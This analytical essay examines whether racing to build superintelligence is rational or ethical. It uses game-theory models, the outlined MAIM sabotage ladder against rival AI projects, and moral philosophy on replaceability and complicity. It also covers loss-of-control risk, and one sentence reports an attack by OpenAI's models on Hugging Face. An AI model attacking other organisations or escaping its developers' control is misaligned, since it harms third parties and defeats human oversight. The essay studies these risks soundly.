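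Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, drop that limit. They assume that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. These assumptions might lead the United States to race, but they argue that the same assumptions make the race extremely dangerous, because it would raise the risk of war between great powers, of losing control of the AI, and of liberal democracy not surviving at home. They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does, but races if it expects the other to.

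The two kinds of dilemma call for different remedies. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by breaking a promise to hold back when the other keeps it, so the promise won't hold unless someone will punish violations. In a trust dilemma, neither side wants to break the promise if the other keeps it, so each needs only good evidence that the other is keeping it.

Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about their expectations, compared the AI race in TIME in 2023 to a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach the riches by stepping carefully, but one person considers sprinting because he thinks he would sprint more carefully than Bob, who might sprint too. Grace wrote that somebody can at least win an ordinary arms race, but that the winner of this one may be the AI.

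### A worked example

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out how bad a catastrophe has to be before holding back makes sense. They model two states, each of which decides once whether to race to superintelligence or to adopt a moratorium, meaning a halt to a kind of development for a time or until conditions are met. Five quantities determine the result:

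- The capability gap, Δ, is how far the front-runner leads.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, uses the value of a safe win as its unit, and can exceed 1.
- The uncertainty, σ, covers whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. When it is high, a small lead counts for less.
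- The safety level, s, is the chance that the winner's system does not cause a catastrophe. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.

A state's expected utility, with r standing for the rival's safety level, is

EU = P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

The first bracket is the value of winning, adjusted for the chance that the state's own system causes a catastrophe. The second is the value of losing, adjusted for the chance that the rival's system does. If both states make the same choice, the front-runner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), which is one half when they are level. If only one races, its odds of winning are multiplied by e^B, where B = (1 − s)/σ.

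Setting the value of pausing equal to the value of racing gives two thresholds for each state. Let P be its chance of winning when both make the same choice. It should pause if its rival pauses when

C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B))(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1

and it should pause even if its rival races when

C ≥ sW(e^B − 1)(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1

Roussel and colleagues use these thresholds to describe four strategic worlds. In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, either both pause or both race, depending on what each expects of the other. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Subversion, the front-runner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

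The table below shows the payoffs for two states that are exactly level, with W = 1, s = 0.85 and σ = 0.2. These payoffs and all the thresholds that follow are calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Choices | Own payoff | If C = 0.5 | If C = 1.5 | If C = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Race while the rival pauses | 0.577 − 0.102C | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Pause while the rival races | 0.321 − 0.102C | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
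| Both race | 0.425 − 0.15C | 0.35 | 0.20 | −0.03 |

When C is below about 0.76, racing is better whatever the rival does, so the game is again a prisoner's dilemma. When C is between about 0.76 and 2.16, each state prefers to do whatever the other does. When C is above about 2.16, pausing is better even if the rival races. Subversion cannot occur here because evenly matched states have the same thresholds.

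With W at 1, a safe win is worth 1, a safe defeat is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −C. C is therefore the drop from defeat to catastrophe, measured as a multiple of the drop from victory to defeat. A government is in a prisoner's dilemma if it thinks the first drop is less than about three-quarters the size of the second. For someone who thinks human extinction would be many times worse than Chinese or American dominance, C is far above both thresholds.

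### How far to trust the thresholds

The upper threshold depends on an odd definition of pausing. In this model, a state that pauses still beats a racing rival 32% of the time, and if both pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, with no risk. "Pausing" is closer to developing slowly and perfectly safely than to stopping. If a state that paused could never beat a racing rival, the rival would build its risky system either way. The state would then gain nothing by pausing, and racing would be the best response to a racing rival however high C was.

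*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, uses a simpler model in which nobody builds superintelligence if both sides pause. Let p be the chance of doom. If one side pauses, the other prefers to pause too when doom is at least (1 − p)/p times as bad as winning is good. Doom has to be at least nine times as bad at a 10% risk, and 99 times at 1%.

At the 15% risk that Roussel and colleagues use, the same formula gives about 5.7, far above their 0.76. The numbers differ partly because the post measures doom from a world where nobody builds, while Roussel and colleagues measure it from defeat. But they differ mainly because a state that pauses gives up the prize completely in the post's model and keeps an even chance of winning it in the other. A government deciding whether a real moratorium would serve its interests should probably expect a threshold nearer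 to 5.7, though even that is low for anyone who takes extinction seriously.

The 15% is an assumption too. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys of AI researchers, in which median estimates of the chance of extinction are around 5%, and between 38% and 51% of respondents see at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. But those surveys asked about AI in general, and did not ask separately about AI built in a race and AI built with care. In the model, the figure also affects both how dangerous a racer's system is and how much speed the racer gains, because both depend on how much care the racer gives up. If the risk were 5%, the thresholds would be about 1.21 and 1.70, which would make the prisoner's dilemma more likely but pausing alone easier to justify.

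The thresholds are more sensitive to σ. If σ falls from 0.2 to 0.1, so that the faster developer wins more reliably, the thresholds rise to about 1.59 and 8.86. Nobody knows how to measure σ, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The order of the three zones is the sound result. As catastrophe becomes worse relative to defeat, a prisoner's dilemma turns into a trust dilemma, and may then turn into a case for pausing alone.

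Leaders also act on perceived rather than true costs. Roussel and colleagues think the perceived cost is rising, and cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew over 30,000 signatures, and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park later that year. But much of this evidence concerns researchers and the public, and a president who says that "whoever wins AI wins" may estimate C to be far lower than they do.

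Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red", which amounts to a C below zero. They fear that similar reasoning could lead officials to accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control of AI. By their account, the Manhattan Project was stricter. When its scientists worried that the first explosion might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million.

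### What if the rival is certain to race?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave this question open, but researchers at the RAND Corporation, a think tank with long ties to the American military, answer it. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, have two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. The first to reach AGI gets A and the second gets B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the danger. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

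(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating against a cautious rival. Suppose first place is worth 100, second place is worth 20, and the cautious country has a 30% chance of coming first. Accelerating then raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 70%, for a gain of 0.2 × 80 = 16. If the loss from the danger is less than 16, both countries race. If it is greater, they are in a coordination game in which both stay at the baseline if each trusts the other to, and both accelerate if not. This is the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe.

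In this model, accelerating is always the best reply to a rival that accelerates, however high c is, because a single racer is enough to create all of the danger. A country that joins the race adds no danger and improves its chance of coming first. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the result could change if two racers were more dangerous than one.

The choice therefore depends mainly on whether a second racer adds to the danger. Suppose again that the two states are evenly matched and W is 1, and that a state which pauses has no chance of winning. Suppose also that both racers build superintelligence, and that each system has its own 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.85², or about 28%. Joining the race raises the risk by nearly 13 percentage points in return for a 36% chance of a safe win, so pausing is better once C exceeds about 2.8.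 Even a government that is certain its rival will race therefore has a reason to stay out, if its own project would be a separate source of danger and it thinks catastrophe far worse than defeat. This reason disappears if the first superintelligence prevents anyone from building a second, as the LessWrong post assumes.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a more pessimistic model, with a "suicide region" where racing for a decisive strategic advantage is the only rational strategy even though everyone shares the risk of ruin. Each player considers its own ruin but not its rival's, so both deploy AI sooner than would be best for the two together. An agreement to share enough of the prize eliminates this region. The result depends on the winner taking nearly everything, which is a contested claim about AI.

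### What would the winner get?

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) counts a strategic advantage as decisive only if its holder can keep it indefinitely. Between nuclear powers, the holder would also have to reduce the harm it expects from retaliation to a tolerable level. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine AI that could locate every missile submarine and mobile launcher, or an impenetrable missile defence. They also imagine weapons that would give a state great power without neutralising its rival's nuclear weapons, such as a cyberweapon that could destroy a country's infrastructure all at once.

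Patell and Guest think it "not at all clear" that such an advantage is possible, because many demanding technical conditions would have to be met at once. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that there may be no single step in AI capability that is enough. A country might dominate only if it were at capability level 30 while its rival was at level 15, and rivals can keep the gap smaller than that by stealing models. AI companies are at about level two or three on a common five-level security scale, and only level five would keep out a determined great power. Recursive self-improvement might still open a large gap, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its own systems, in which case no country would have the advantage.

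Whether racing is the best choice depends heavily on the size of the prize. If W falls from 1 to 0.7 in the example above, the two thresholds fall from 0.76 and 2.16 to about 0.23 and 1.22. People who argue for racing because the winner would dominate the world are relying on one of the least certain claims in the debate.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thinks superintelligence will be decisive and that the survival of the free world depends on who gets it first. He also argues that a lead makes the leader safer, because "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). In his view, the leader could use part of its lead for extra safety work when it mattered most, and then negotiate an international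 safety regime from a position of strength.

The formulas of Roussel and colleagues support half of this. If one state leads by enough to win 73% of the time when both make the same choice, with everything else as before, it should pause even against a racing rival once C exceeds about 0.70, compared with 2.16 when the states are level. A lead therefore does make it easier to be careful. But the laggard should race against a pausing leader unless C exceeds about 1.57, compared with 0.76 before. Between 0.70 and 1.57 the states are in Subversion, where the leader pauses and the laggard races, which raises the laggard's chance of winning from 27% to 44%. In the part of that range above 0.76, two level states could have paused together if they trusted each other. Above 1.57 the lead helps, because the leader will pause in any case and the laggard then prefers to pause as well.

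Some experimental evidence supports worrying about the side that is behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind drove unsafe development in a repeated game where the unsafe choice always earns more points in the current round but adds to a player's risk of losing everything. Two players who are always safe can expect 59 points each. Two who are always unsafe can expect 68 points each multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster, so they do worse than the safe pair once the risk of disaster passes about 13%.

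Aschenbrenner's plan also depends on how the leading state uses its advantage. Rendall and colleagues point out that he expects Washington to want a safety regime, although the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be under control. He also expects China to wait while the United States gets far enough ahead to dictate terms. An American monopoly on superintelligence could protect the country from a foreign dictator, but it could also help someone become a dictator in America.

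### Racing can make the rival race

A dominance argument compares American policies first if China races and then if it doesn't, and assumes that American policy has no effect on which happens. But each government watches the other, and a country's visible push for superintelligence is strong evidence that it thinks superintelligence is worth having.

Even a modest effect of one country's choice on its rival's can reverse the conclusion. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intended only the order of their final payoffs to count, but the numerical values can illustrate the point. If the rival races with probability q when the country races, and with a lower probability p when it holds back, then under those values racing is worth 3 − 2q and holding back is worth 3 − 3p. Holding back is therefore better whenever p is less than two-thirds of q. For example, if the rival would race nine times in ten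 when the country races, holding back is better as long as it reduces that to below six times in ten.

With the advocates' original numbers, where racing is strictly dominant, restraint must have a much larger effect on the rival to be the better choice. If it cuts the chance that the rival races from 90% to 20%, holding back is worth 2.4 and racing 2.2, but if it cuts the chance only to 30%, holding back is no longer better. It is doubtful that American restraint would affect China that much. It is easier to believe that American racing would have some effect, since there is little sign that the Chinese government has yet committed to a race for superintelligence.

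Governments and companies also make these decisions repeatedly. Abraham and colleagues extend their model to many rounds. AGI may arrive in any of them, and until it does, the countries earn ordinary returns on AI. Each country can then threaten to accelerate permanently if the other ever accelerates. If AGI is unlikely in any one round and careful development brings higher returns than a mutual race, this threat can keep both countries at the baseline. The threat weakens as AGI gets closer, because a country that cheats has less future income to lose. Governments should therefore find an agreement easier to keep if they make it early.

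*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously adjust their speed while safety research advances at its own steady rate. Disaster becomes possible only when the more capable firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle. When the danger is low, the firms always race. When it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the leader waits for safety research to catch up. At intermediate levels, both patterns are stable, and expectations determine which one the firms follow, much as in Trust.

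The firms in this model care only about profit, and they will accept considerable danger for it. Pacing together pays better than racing together only when the yearly risk of disaster exceeds the growth in profits that firms give up by pacing. If racing raised profits by 10% a year and pacing by 5%, the risk of disaster would have to exceed roughly 5% a year for pacing to pay better. Secrecy makes cheating more attractive, because firms that can hide new capabilities for a time before deploying them can each build a lead before their rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

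### Sabotage and preventive war

The payoff tables give each state two choices, but a state that is losing the race can also try to stop the leader. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states would do this before a rival finished building a superintelligence, because the rival might lose control of it and endanger everyone, or keep control and have every other state at its mercy.

"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a ladder of possible attacks. A state would begin with spying and move on to covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. It would then escalate to open cyberattacks on data centres and the power plants that supply them, then missile strikes, then threats against unrelated targets. The paper cites Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment plant, as a precedent for covert sabotage. Defence would be hard, because burying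 a data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and total spending could reach several hundred billion dollars. The paper calls the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and argues that it is already the default.

If they are right, a state has little to gain by racing alone, because no state would be able to win. They therefore oppose an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, which satellites could easily find and a rival could attack. They also reject a voluntary moratorium. Armed forces want the capabilities it would prohibit, they say, and without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They want the threat of sabotage to restrain states in place of a treaty, at least until states have better ways to inspect each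 other's projects.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that it could do so for long. Sabotage can destroy a training run, but better algorithms and chips would keep spreading, and eventually a developer might not need one giant data centre that an enemy could target. If companies learned to keep hackers out, an enemy could stop them only with missiles. Deterrence also works only if both governments already believe that superintelligence would be either decisive or disastrous. A leader who thought it was science fiction would see no reason to expect an attack and would keep developing AI.

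Rendall and colleagues find the likelihood of war hard to judge. They can hardly imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over what looks like harmless research. Yet the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962 and seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the same decade. They think an attack would become much more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, where the United States and China could already go to war.

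Patell and Guest point out that a government may attack because it believes its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage, even if no such advantage is possible. It may also blame a rival state for what a company there does. When Google's DeepMind built a program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated it as a sign of American state power. A firm that tells investors it is about to build superintelligence could therefore alarm a foreign army, whatever the firm's own government intends.

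Patell and Guest suggest that the United States reassure its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They admit that such a promise is hard to believe. A country with overwhelming power could break its word with few consequences, and its next leaders might not share the intentions of those who made the promise. But if an adversary already doubts that a decisive advantage is possible, or that the United States would gain one, even a little reassurance might be enough to keep it from attacking.

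Some preparations would be useful whether or not a rival races. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. These measures would make coming second less dangerous, which would lower W in the models above and weaken the reason to race.

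The United States has given up some of its own advantage before to make a rival less afraid. Patell and Guest note that at several points in the Cold War, it designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for the ability to win a nuclear war.

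## Does it excuse an act that someone else would do it anyway?

Unlike governments, engineers and companies cannot appeal to a duty to protect citizens. When they say that a rival would build the technology anyway, they rely on the claim that an otherwise wrong act is permissible if someone else would do it. Philosophers have argued over this claim for about fifty years, and their best-known example is a job in a weapons laboratory.

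### George and his keener colleague

Bernard Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, imagined George, a young chemist who cannot find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he opposes such weapons. The older man replies that he isn't keen on them either, but that the laboratory will continue even if George refuses. He also knows that the job would then go to a man of George's age who has no such scruples and would probably pursue the research with more zeal. He wants George partly because that zeal alarms him.

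Utilitarians judge acts by their effects on everyone's happiness. By that test George should accept, because his family would be better off and the weapons research would go more slowly. Williams thought many people would doubt this answer, and he objected that utilitarians have to regard it as obviously right.

Williams traced the utilitarian verdict to a doctrine he called negative responsibility. If only outcomes matter, people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do themselves, so George would be responsible for what his zealous colleague does. Williams thought this left out the colleague, who has his own plans and will be the one carrying them out. In a second case, a traveller called Jim meets soldiers who are about to shoot twenty captives. Their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim will shoot one. Williams wrote that if Jim refused and the captain said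 "you leave me with no alternative", the captain would be lying. In the same way, a company that declines to build AI doesn't force its rival to build it.

Williams's main objection was about integrity. People organise their lives around commitments to a person, a cause or an institution, and one of his examples was the abolition of chemical and biological warfare. A utilitarian George must count his opposition to these weapons as one satisfaction among many, and drop it whenever other people's plans mean that doing so would produce more satisfaction overall. Williams called this demand "in the most literal sense, an attack on his integrity".

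Williams concluded that George should not take the job. But he also thought Jim should probably shoot, so he did not believe that what others would do is always irrelevant. He did not fully explain the difference between the cases, though he suggested it might matter that Jim's captives are real people standing in front of him. AI developers are more like George in this respect, because the people they hope to save from a worse developer are hypothetical.

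The philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975), in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, replied that when people insist on keeping their own hands clean, others may suffer for it. He called this attitude the Solzhenitsyn principle, after Alexander Solzhenitsyn's statement in his Nobel lecture that lies might come into the world and even dominate it, but not through him. Glover denied that people lose their integrity whenever they overrule a moral feeling. An atheist who feels guilty for staying in bed on a Sunday, for example, can reasonably ignore the guilt. Glover could admire a Jim who could not bring himself to shoot, but he had less patience with a Jim who let nineteen more people die because he had read an article by Bernard Williams and concluded that he had to keep his integrity.

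Glover also suspected that the principle depends on a dubious moral difference between doing harm and allowing it. Williams had partly answered this in advance by putting more weight on the difference between one's own projects and someone else's.

William MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, granted Williams's verdict on George but gave a counterexample. Friedrich Engels hated capitalism but worked for years at a capitalist firm to pay for Karl Marx's research. MacAskill thinks this showed more integrity than refusing the job would have. By the same reasoning, people whose deepest commitment is to preventing an AI catastrophe can join an AI company without betraying themselves, provided that joining helps to prevent one, which is a question about consequences and not about integrity.

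### Small differences and no difference

Glover began with a scientist who develops chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that his country would do better not to research them, but says, correctly, that someone else will do the work if he doesn't. Glover worried about how far this excuse extends, since someone else is always willing to work as a hired killer or torturer.

He separated the claim that an act makes only a small difference from the claim that it makes none, and he argued against the first with a story. A hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's meal. The next week the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes a single bean from every bowl instead. Every bowl holds a hundred beans, and no villager could notice the loss of one. Each bandit leaves believing he has harmed nobody, but the villagers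 go as hungry as they did the week before.

Glover defended what he called the principle of divisibility, that if a hundred acts together do a noticeable harm, each does a hundredth of it. The principle could apply to an AI company that says its latest model brings dangerous systems only a few weeks closer. If many such releases together use up years that safety researchers needed, each company is responsible for the weeks its own release used up.

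The weapons scientist has a better excuse than the bandits, because if he refuses, the same research still gets done in full. People often reply by asking what would happen if everyone did the same. Drawing on the philosopher David Lyons, Glover thought this reply failed because a fair description of the scientist's act has to include that someone equally qualified would take his place. If every scientist in exactly that position took the job, the result would be no worse than if they all refused.

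Glover thought side effects were more likely to provide an answer. The scientist could do useful research elsewhere, which the other applicant might not do. Colleagues who respect him will think a little better of weapons research if he joins and a little worse of it if he refuses on principle. He can campaign against the weapons more effectively if he does not make them. If he takes the job meaning to work slowly, he will have to deceive people every day, and that habit may spread to the rest of his life.

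Glover called side effects that reinforce themselves spirals. When people sell a currency, for example, confidence in it falls, so more people sell. An AI race can work the same way, since each new competitor gives the others another reason to hurry. A company that counts only the effects of its own models therefore understates the difference it makes.

Glover admitted that side effects do not always defeat the excuse. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might be right to take the job. In such cases, he thought, people should accept the argument, though they should sometimes avoid publicising it. Williams had also said that George was too little known for his choice to set much of a precedent. The head of a leading AI company is much better known, and when he says in public that building is acceptable because others will build anyway, less careful developers can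 repeat the argument.

### Harm that several people cause together

Sometimes no single act makes a difference because more than one person is causing the same harm. In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) described two people who shoot a man at the same time, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. If only the effects of single acts mattered, neither would have done wrong, which is absurd. Parfit concluded that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

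He defined the group as the smallest set of people such that, if they had all acted differently, the harm would not have happened. The two gunmen form such a group. Adding a bystander would make it larger than necessary, so the bystander is innocent.

The same reasoning covers a case with a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. Each torturer presses a button that increases every victim's pain by an amount too small to notice, but together they cause agony. Parfit thought each of them acts as wrongly as a torturer who inflicts all of one victim's pain himself.

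AI companies that build at the same time resemble the two gunmen. If two of them release systems that would each cause the same catastrophe, neither can excuse itself by pointing to the other. Parfit's rule is harder to apply to George because if he takes the job, his colleague won't, and there is no second act to combine with his. The rule therefore counts more clearly against competing companies than against an employee who fills a single post.

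Another of Parfit's cases is more favourable to a careful company. X tricks a man into drinking poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Y knows this, and can save another person's life by doing something that will also kill the poisoned man immediately and painlessly. Parfit thought Y should do it, and that only X had harmed the man. A careful AI company may see itself as Y, doing some good in a disaster that others have already made unavoidable. But Y had no part in the poisoning, while a company whose progress makes its rivals hurry has helped to create the danger, so it can less easily claim to be innocent.

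Many people hold a broader view of complicity, on which anyone who knowingly takes part in a wrong shares responsibility for it, even if the wrong would have happened without them. A getaway driver is still guilty if another driver was waiting around the corner. On this view, George would be complicit in making the weapons no matter how keen his colleague was.

People can be complicit only in something wrong, so the view applies to frontier AI only if building it is wrong, which is the question in dispute. Strong reasons can also outweigh complicity. MacAskill cites Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately kept them inefficient, and used the money to buy the lives of 1,200 Jews. Somebody else would probably have run the factories otherwise, but people admire Schindler for the lives he saved by running them.

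### How replaceable is anyone?

The most careful version of the employee's excuse comes from MacAskill's work on careers. It relies on replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the same thing if you did not. If a doctor at a charity saves ten lives a week and the next applicant would have saved nine, the doctor's taking the job saves one additional life a week.

MacAskill applies the same subtraction to harm. If an engineer at an oil company causes no more pollution than her replacement would have, and gives much of her salary to good causes, nobody is worse off because she took the job, and some people are better off. He argues that the people most at risk from climate change would ask her to take the job if they understood the situation. He does not defend working as a hit man or a concentration camp guard, however much the worker gave away.

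A critic on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog warns that people may get this calculation wrong because they feel fully responsible for the good their donations do but only partly responsible for the harm they cause with colleagues. The post quotes a Wall Street veteran who said that everyone who packaged mortgages into securities would have to give charity "more than they have ever made" to undo the damage.

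The simple subtraction also leaves out what the would-be replacement does instead. In *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, Benjamin Todd (2012) showed that one person's choice sets off a chain of replacements. If George takes the job, his keen colleague might join another weapons laboratory. Likewise, a reckless researcher who loses a post at an AI company to a careful colleague might join a competitor.

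80,000 Hours, the careers organisation that Todd and MacAskill founded, later published a correction, *‘Replaceability’ isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015). It points out that people who fit a job well are probably not especially replaceable. This weakens a gifted AI researcher's claim that her work makes no difference. If she is better than the next applicant at making models more capable, capable models arrive sooner because of her. George's case is different, because the older chemist wanted him partly for being slow, and AI companies don't hire people for that reason.

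Replaceability can also weaken the case for doing good work. In one of Parfit's examples, four people are needed to rescue a hundred trapped miners, and a fifth is ready to help. If one of the five could save ten other people elsewhere, that person should go, because the other four can rescue the miners. Similarly, if a famous laboratory has plenty of excellent applicants for a safety job, one of them might do more good at a university or in government.

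### When does a safer builder lower the risk?

Suppose, for illustration, that our project has a 10% risk of causing a catastrophe and a rival's has a 15% risk. Whether our lower risk is a reason to build depends on how our building would affect the rival.

If our project would replace theirs, as George would replace his colleague, building carries a 10% risk. Abstaining carries a risk of 15% multiplied by *q*, the chance that the rival would have gone ahead. Building lowers the risk only if 0.15*q* is greater than 0.10, so *q* must be more than about 67%. A careful builder who is only fairly sure that the rival would go ahead could therefore increase the risk.

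If our project has a 10% risk of causing a catastrophe, the rival's has a 15% risk, and the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 1 − (0.90 × 0.85), or 23.5%. If we abstained, it would be 15%. Being safer than the rival doesn't prevent this increase, because even a project with a 1% risk would raise the total to nearly 16%. The risks may not be independent, since the same mistake could ruin both projects. At the extreme, if our project fails only when theirs does, the total stays at 15%, so building ours still doesn't reduce the risk.

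"Someone else will" therefore supports building only if our building displaces or restrains the other builder. The table uses the same figures to show how large that effect would have to be.

| Effect of our building | Risk if we abstain | Building lowers the risk only if |
|---|---|---|
| The rival may give up; otherwise both build | 15% | The chance that it gives up is above 63% |
| The rival still builds, but copies our safety methods | 15% | Its own risk falls below 5.6% |
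| Five rivals still build, and all copy our methods | 56% | The risk from each falls below 13.2% |
| Whoever finishes first stops the other, and each has an even chance | 15% | Competition does not push the rival's risk above 20% |

The row with five rivals is the most encouraging for a company that hopes to set an example. Amodei's "race to the top" could justify one more competitor if that company made all the others slightly safer. But the calculation leaves out the possibility that the newcomer would also make its rivals hurry, in which case its safety methods would have to make up for the added risk.

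The last row assumes that the first superintelligence prevents a second. A newcomer with a 10% risk and an even chance of getting there first would then cut the overall risk from 15% to 12.5%. That benefit disappears if competition raises the rival's risk to 20%, or raises both projects' risks by 2.5 percentage points.

A company that makes the safer-builder defence should therefore be able to name the rivals it has displaced or restrained, not just point to its own safety record. The Indian Express' *The AI race has a bigger risk than extinction* recommends that governments consider AI companies' warnings without letting them determine policy, because the companies have a commercial interest in the rules. The same caution makes sense when a company judges itself the safest builder.

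Even a builder that lowered the risk would impose the remaining risk on people who had not agreed to it. Jim's captives begged him to accept the captain's offer, and MacAskill imagines well-informed people asking the engineer to take the oil job. An AI company has no comparable evidence that the people it endangers want it to go ahead.

### Joining a safety-minded laboratory

An employee's choice is closer to George's than the company's is, because a job opening usually involves one post and several applicants. The case for joining a company like Anthropic is that a careful person in that post can do things an outsider can't. Safety researchers there get the access to frontier models that Anthropic says their work requires. Insiders can also argue against a dangerous release before it happens, and the public may pay more attention to them if they later warn of a danger.

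These benefits depend heavily on the job. Somebody who works on alignment, the problem of making AI behave as its developers intend, may lower the risk from the company's own project, while somebody who makes the models more capable speeds up the race and can justify that only through the good the company does as a whole. Alignment work can also speed up the race, because a model that follows instructions more reliably is easier to sell, and the sales pay for the next model.

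Respected researchers also improve a company's reputation by joining it, which is Glover's point about the scientist's colleagues. Each one who joins makes it easier for the next to believe that building frontier AI is responsible.

Their judgment may also change after they join. MacAskill lists corruption by colleagues among the main dangers of taking a controversial job for good reasons. Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, as Frank Landymore reported in Futurism, and resigned earlier in 2026. In a letter to colleagues quoted by The American Bazaar, he wrote that "we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He gave few details, so the letter is weak evidence about any particular decision, but the pressure he describes is the kind MacAskill warns about.

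Money adds to that pressure. In September 2026 Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026). Employees who own shares have a strong incentive to believe that the company should keep going.

MacAskill's remedy for corruption is to declare one's intentions so publicly that abandoning them would be embarrassing. A new employee at an AI company could similarly write down, before starting, what would make them leave.

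### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. His work therefore made models more capable. He had moved to Anthropic partly for its reputation for safety, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. He had been there four months when he announced his resignation on 8 September.

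He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. This makes it harder to dismiss his warning as an attempt to raise the company's value, though he still owned shares in OpenAI.

Coxon said Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first", because they believed nobody else would act as responsibly. He did not accuse the company of faking its concern, and he had not seen it compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he expected that the pressure to race would eventually make it cut corners. He also told Axios that the worry about OpenAI and China sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia", which could help justify pushing ahead.

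If he is right about the paranoia, Anthropic's staff may be overestimating *q*, the chance that a rival would go ahead. In the example where one project replaces the other, a careful builder that put *q* at 90% when it was actually 60% would raise the risk while believing it had lowered it.

His main objection was about who gets to decide. In his resignation thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* gives in Turkish, he argued that no private company should start such a gamble. He added that anyone who tries to rush a solution to alignment ought to be extraordinarily confident that no better path exists, and he thought one did. In his view, recent incidents, including an attack by OpenAI's models on the AI company Hugging Face, had made an agreement among American laboratories more feasible. He said that preventing a global race might require greater sacrifices, and he suggested a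 temporary ban on making models more capable.

Some of his colleagues agreed with him about the danger and stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10%. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Hubinger's view that Anthropic "is trying its best" but has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to find one. According to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*, Hubinger later clarified that he considers today's models low risk and worries about future AI that repeatedly improves itself.

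Samuel Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. He said companies keep building because they fear less responsible competitors and because they face commercial pressure. The inevitability argument covers only the first reason, so a rival's recklessness cannot excuse a company to the extent that it builds because its investors want a return.

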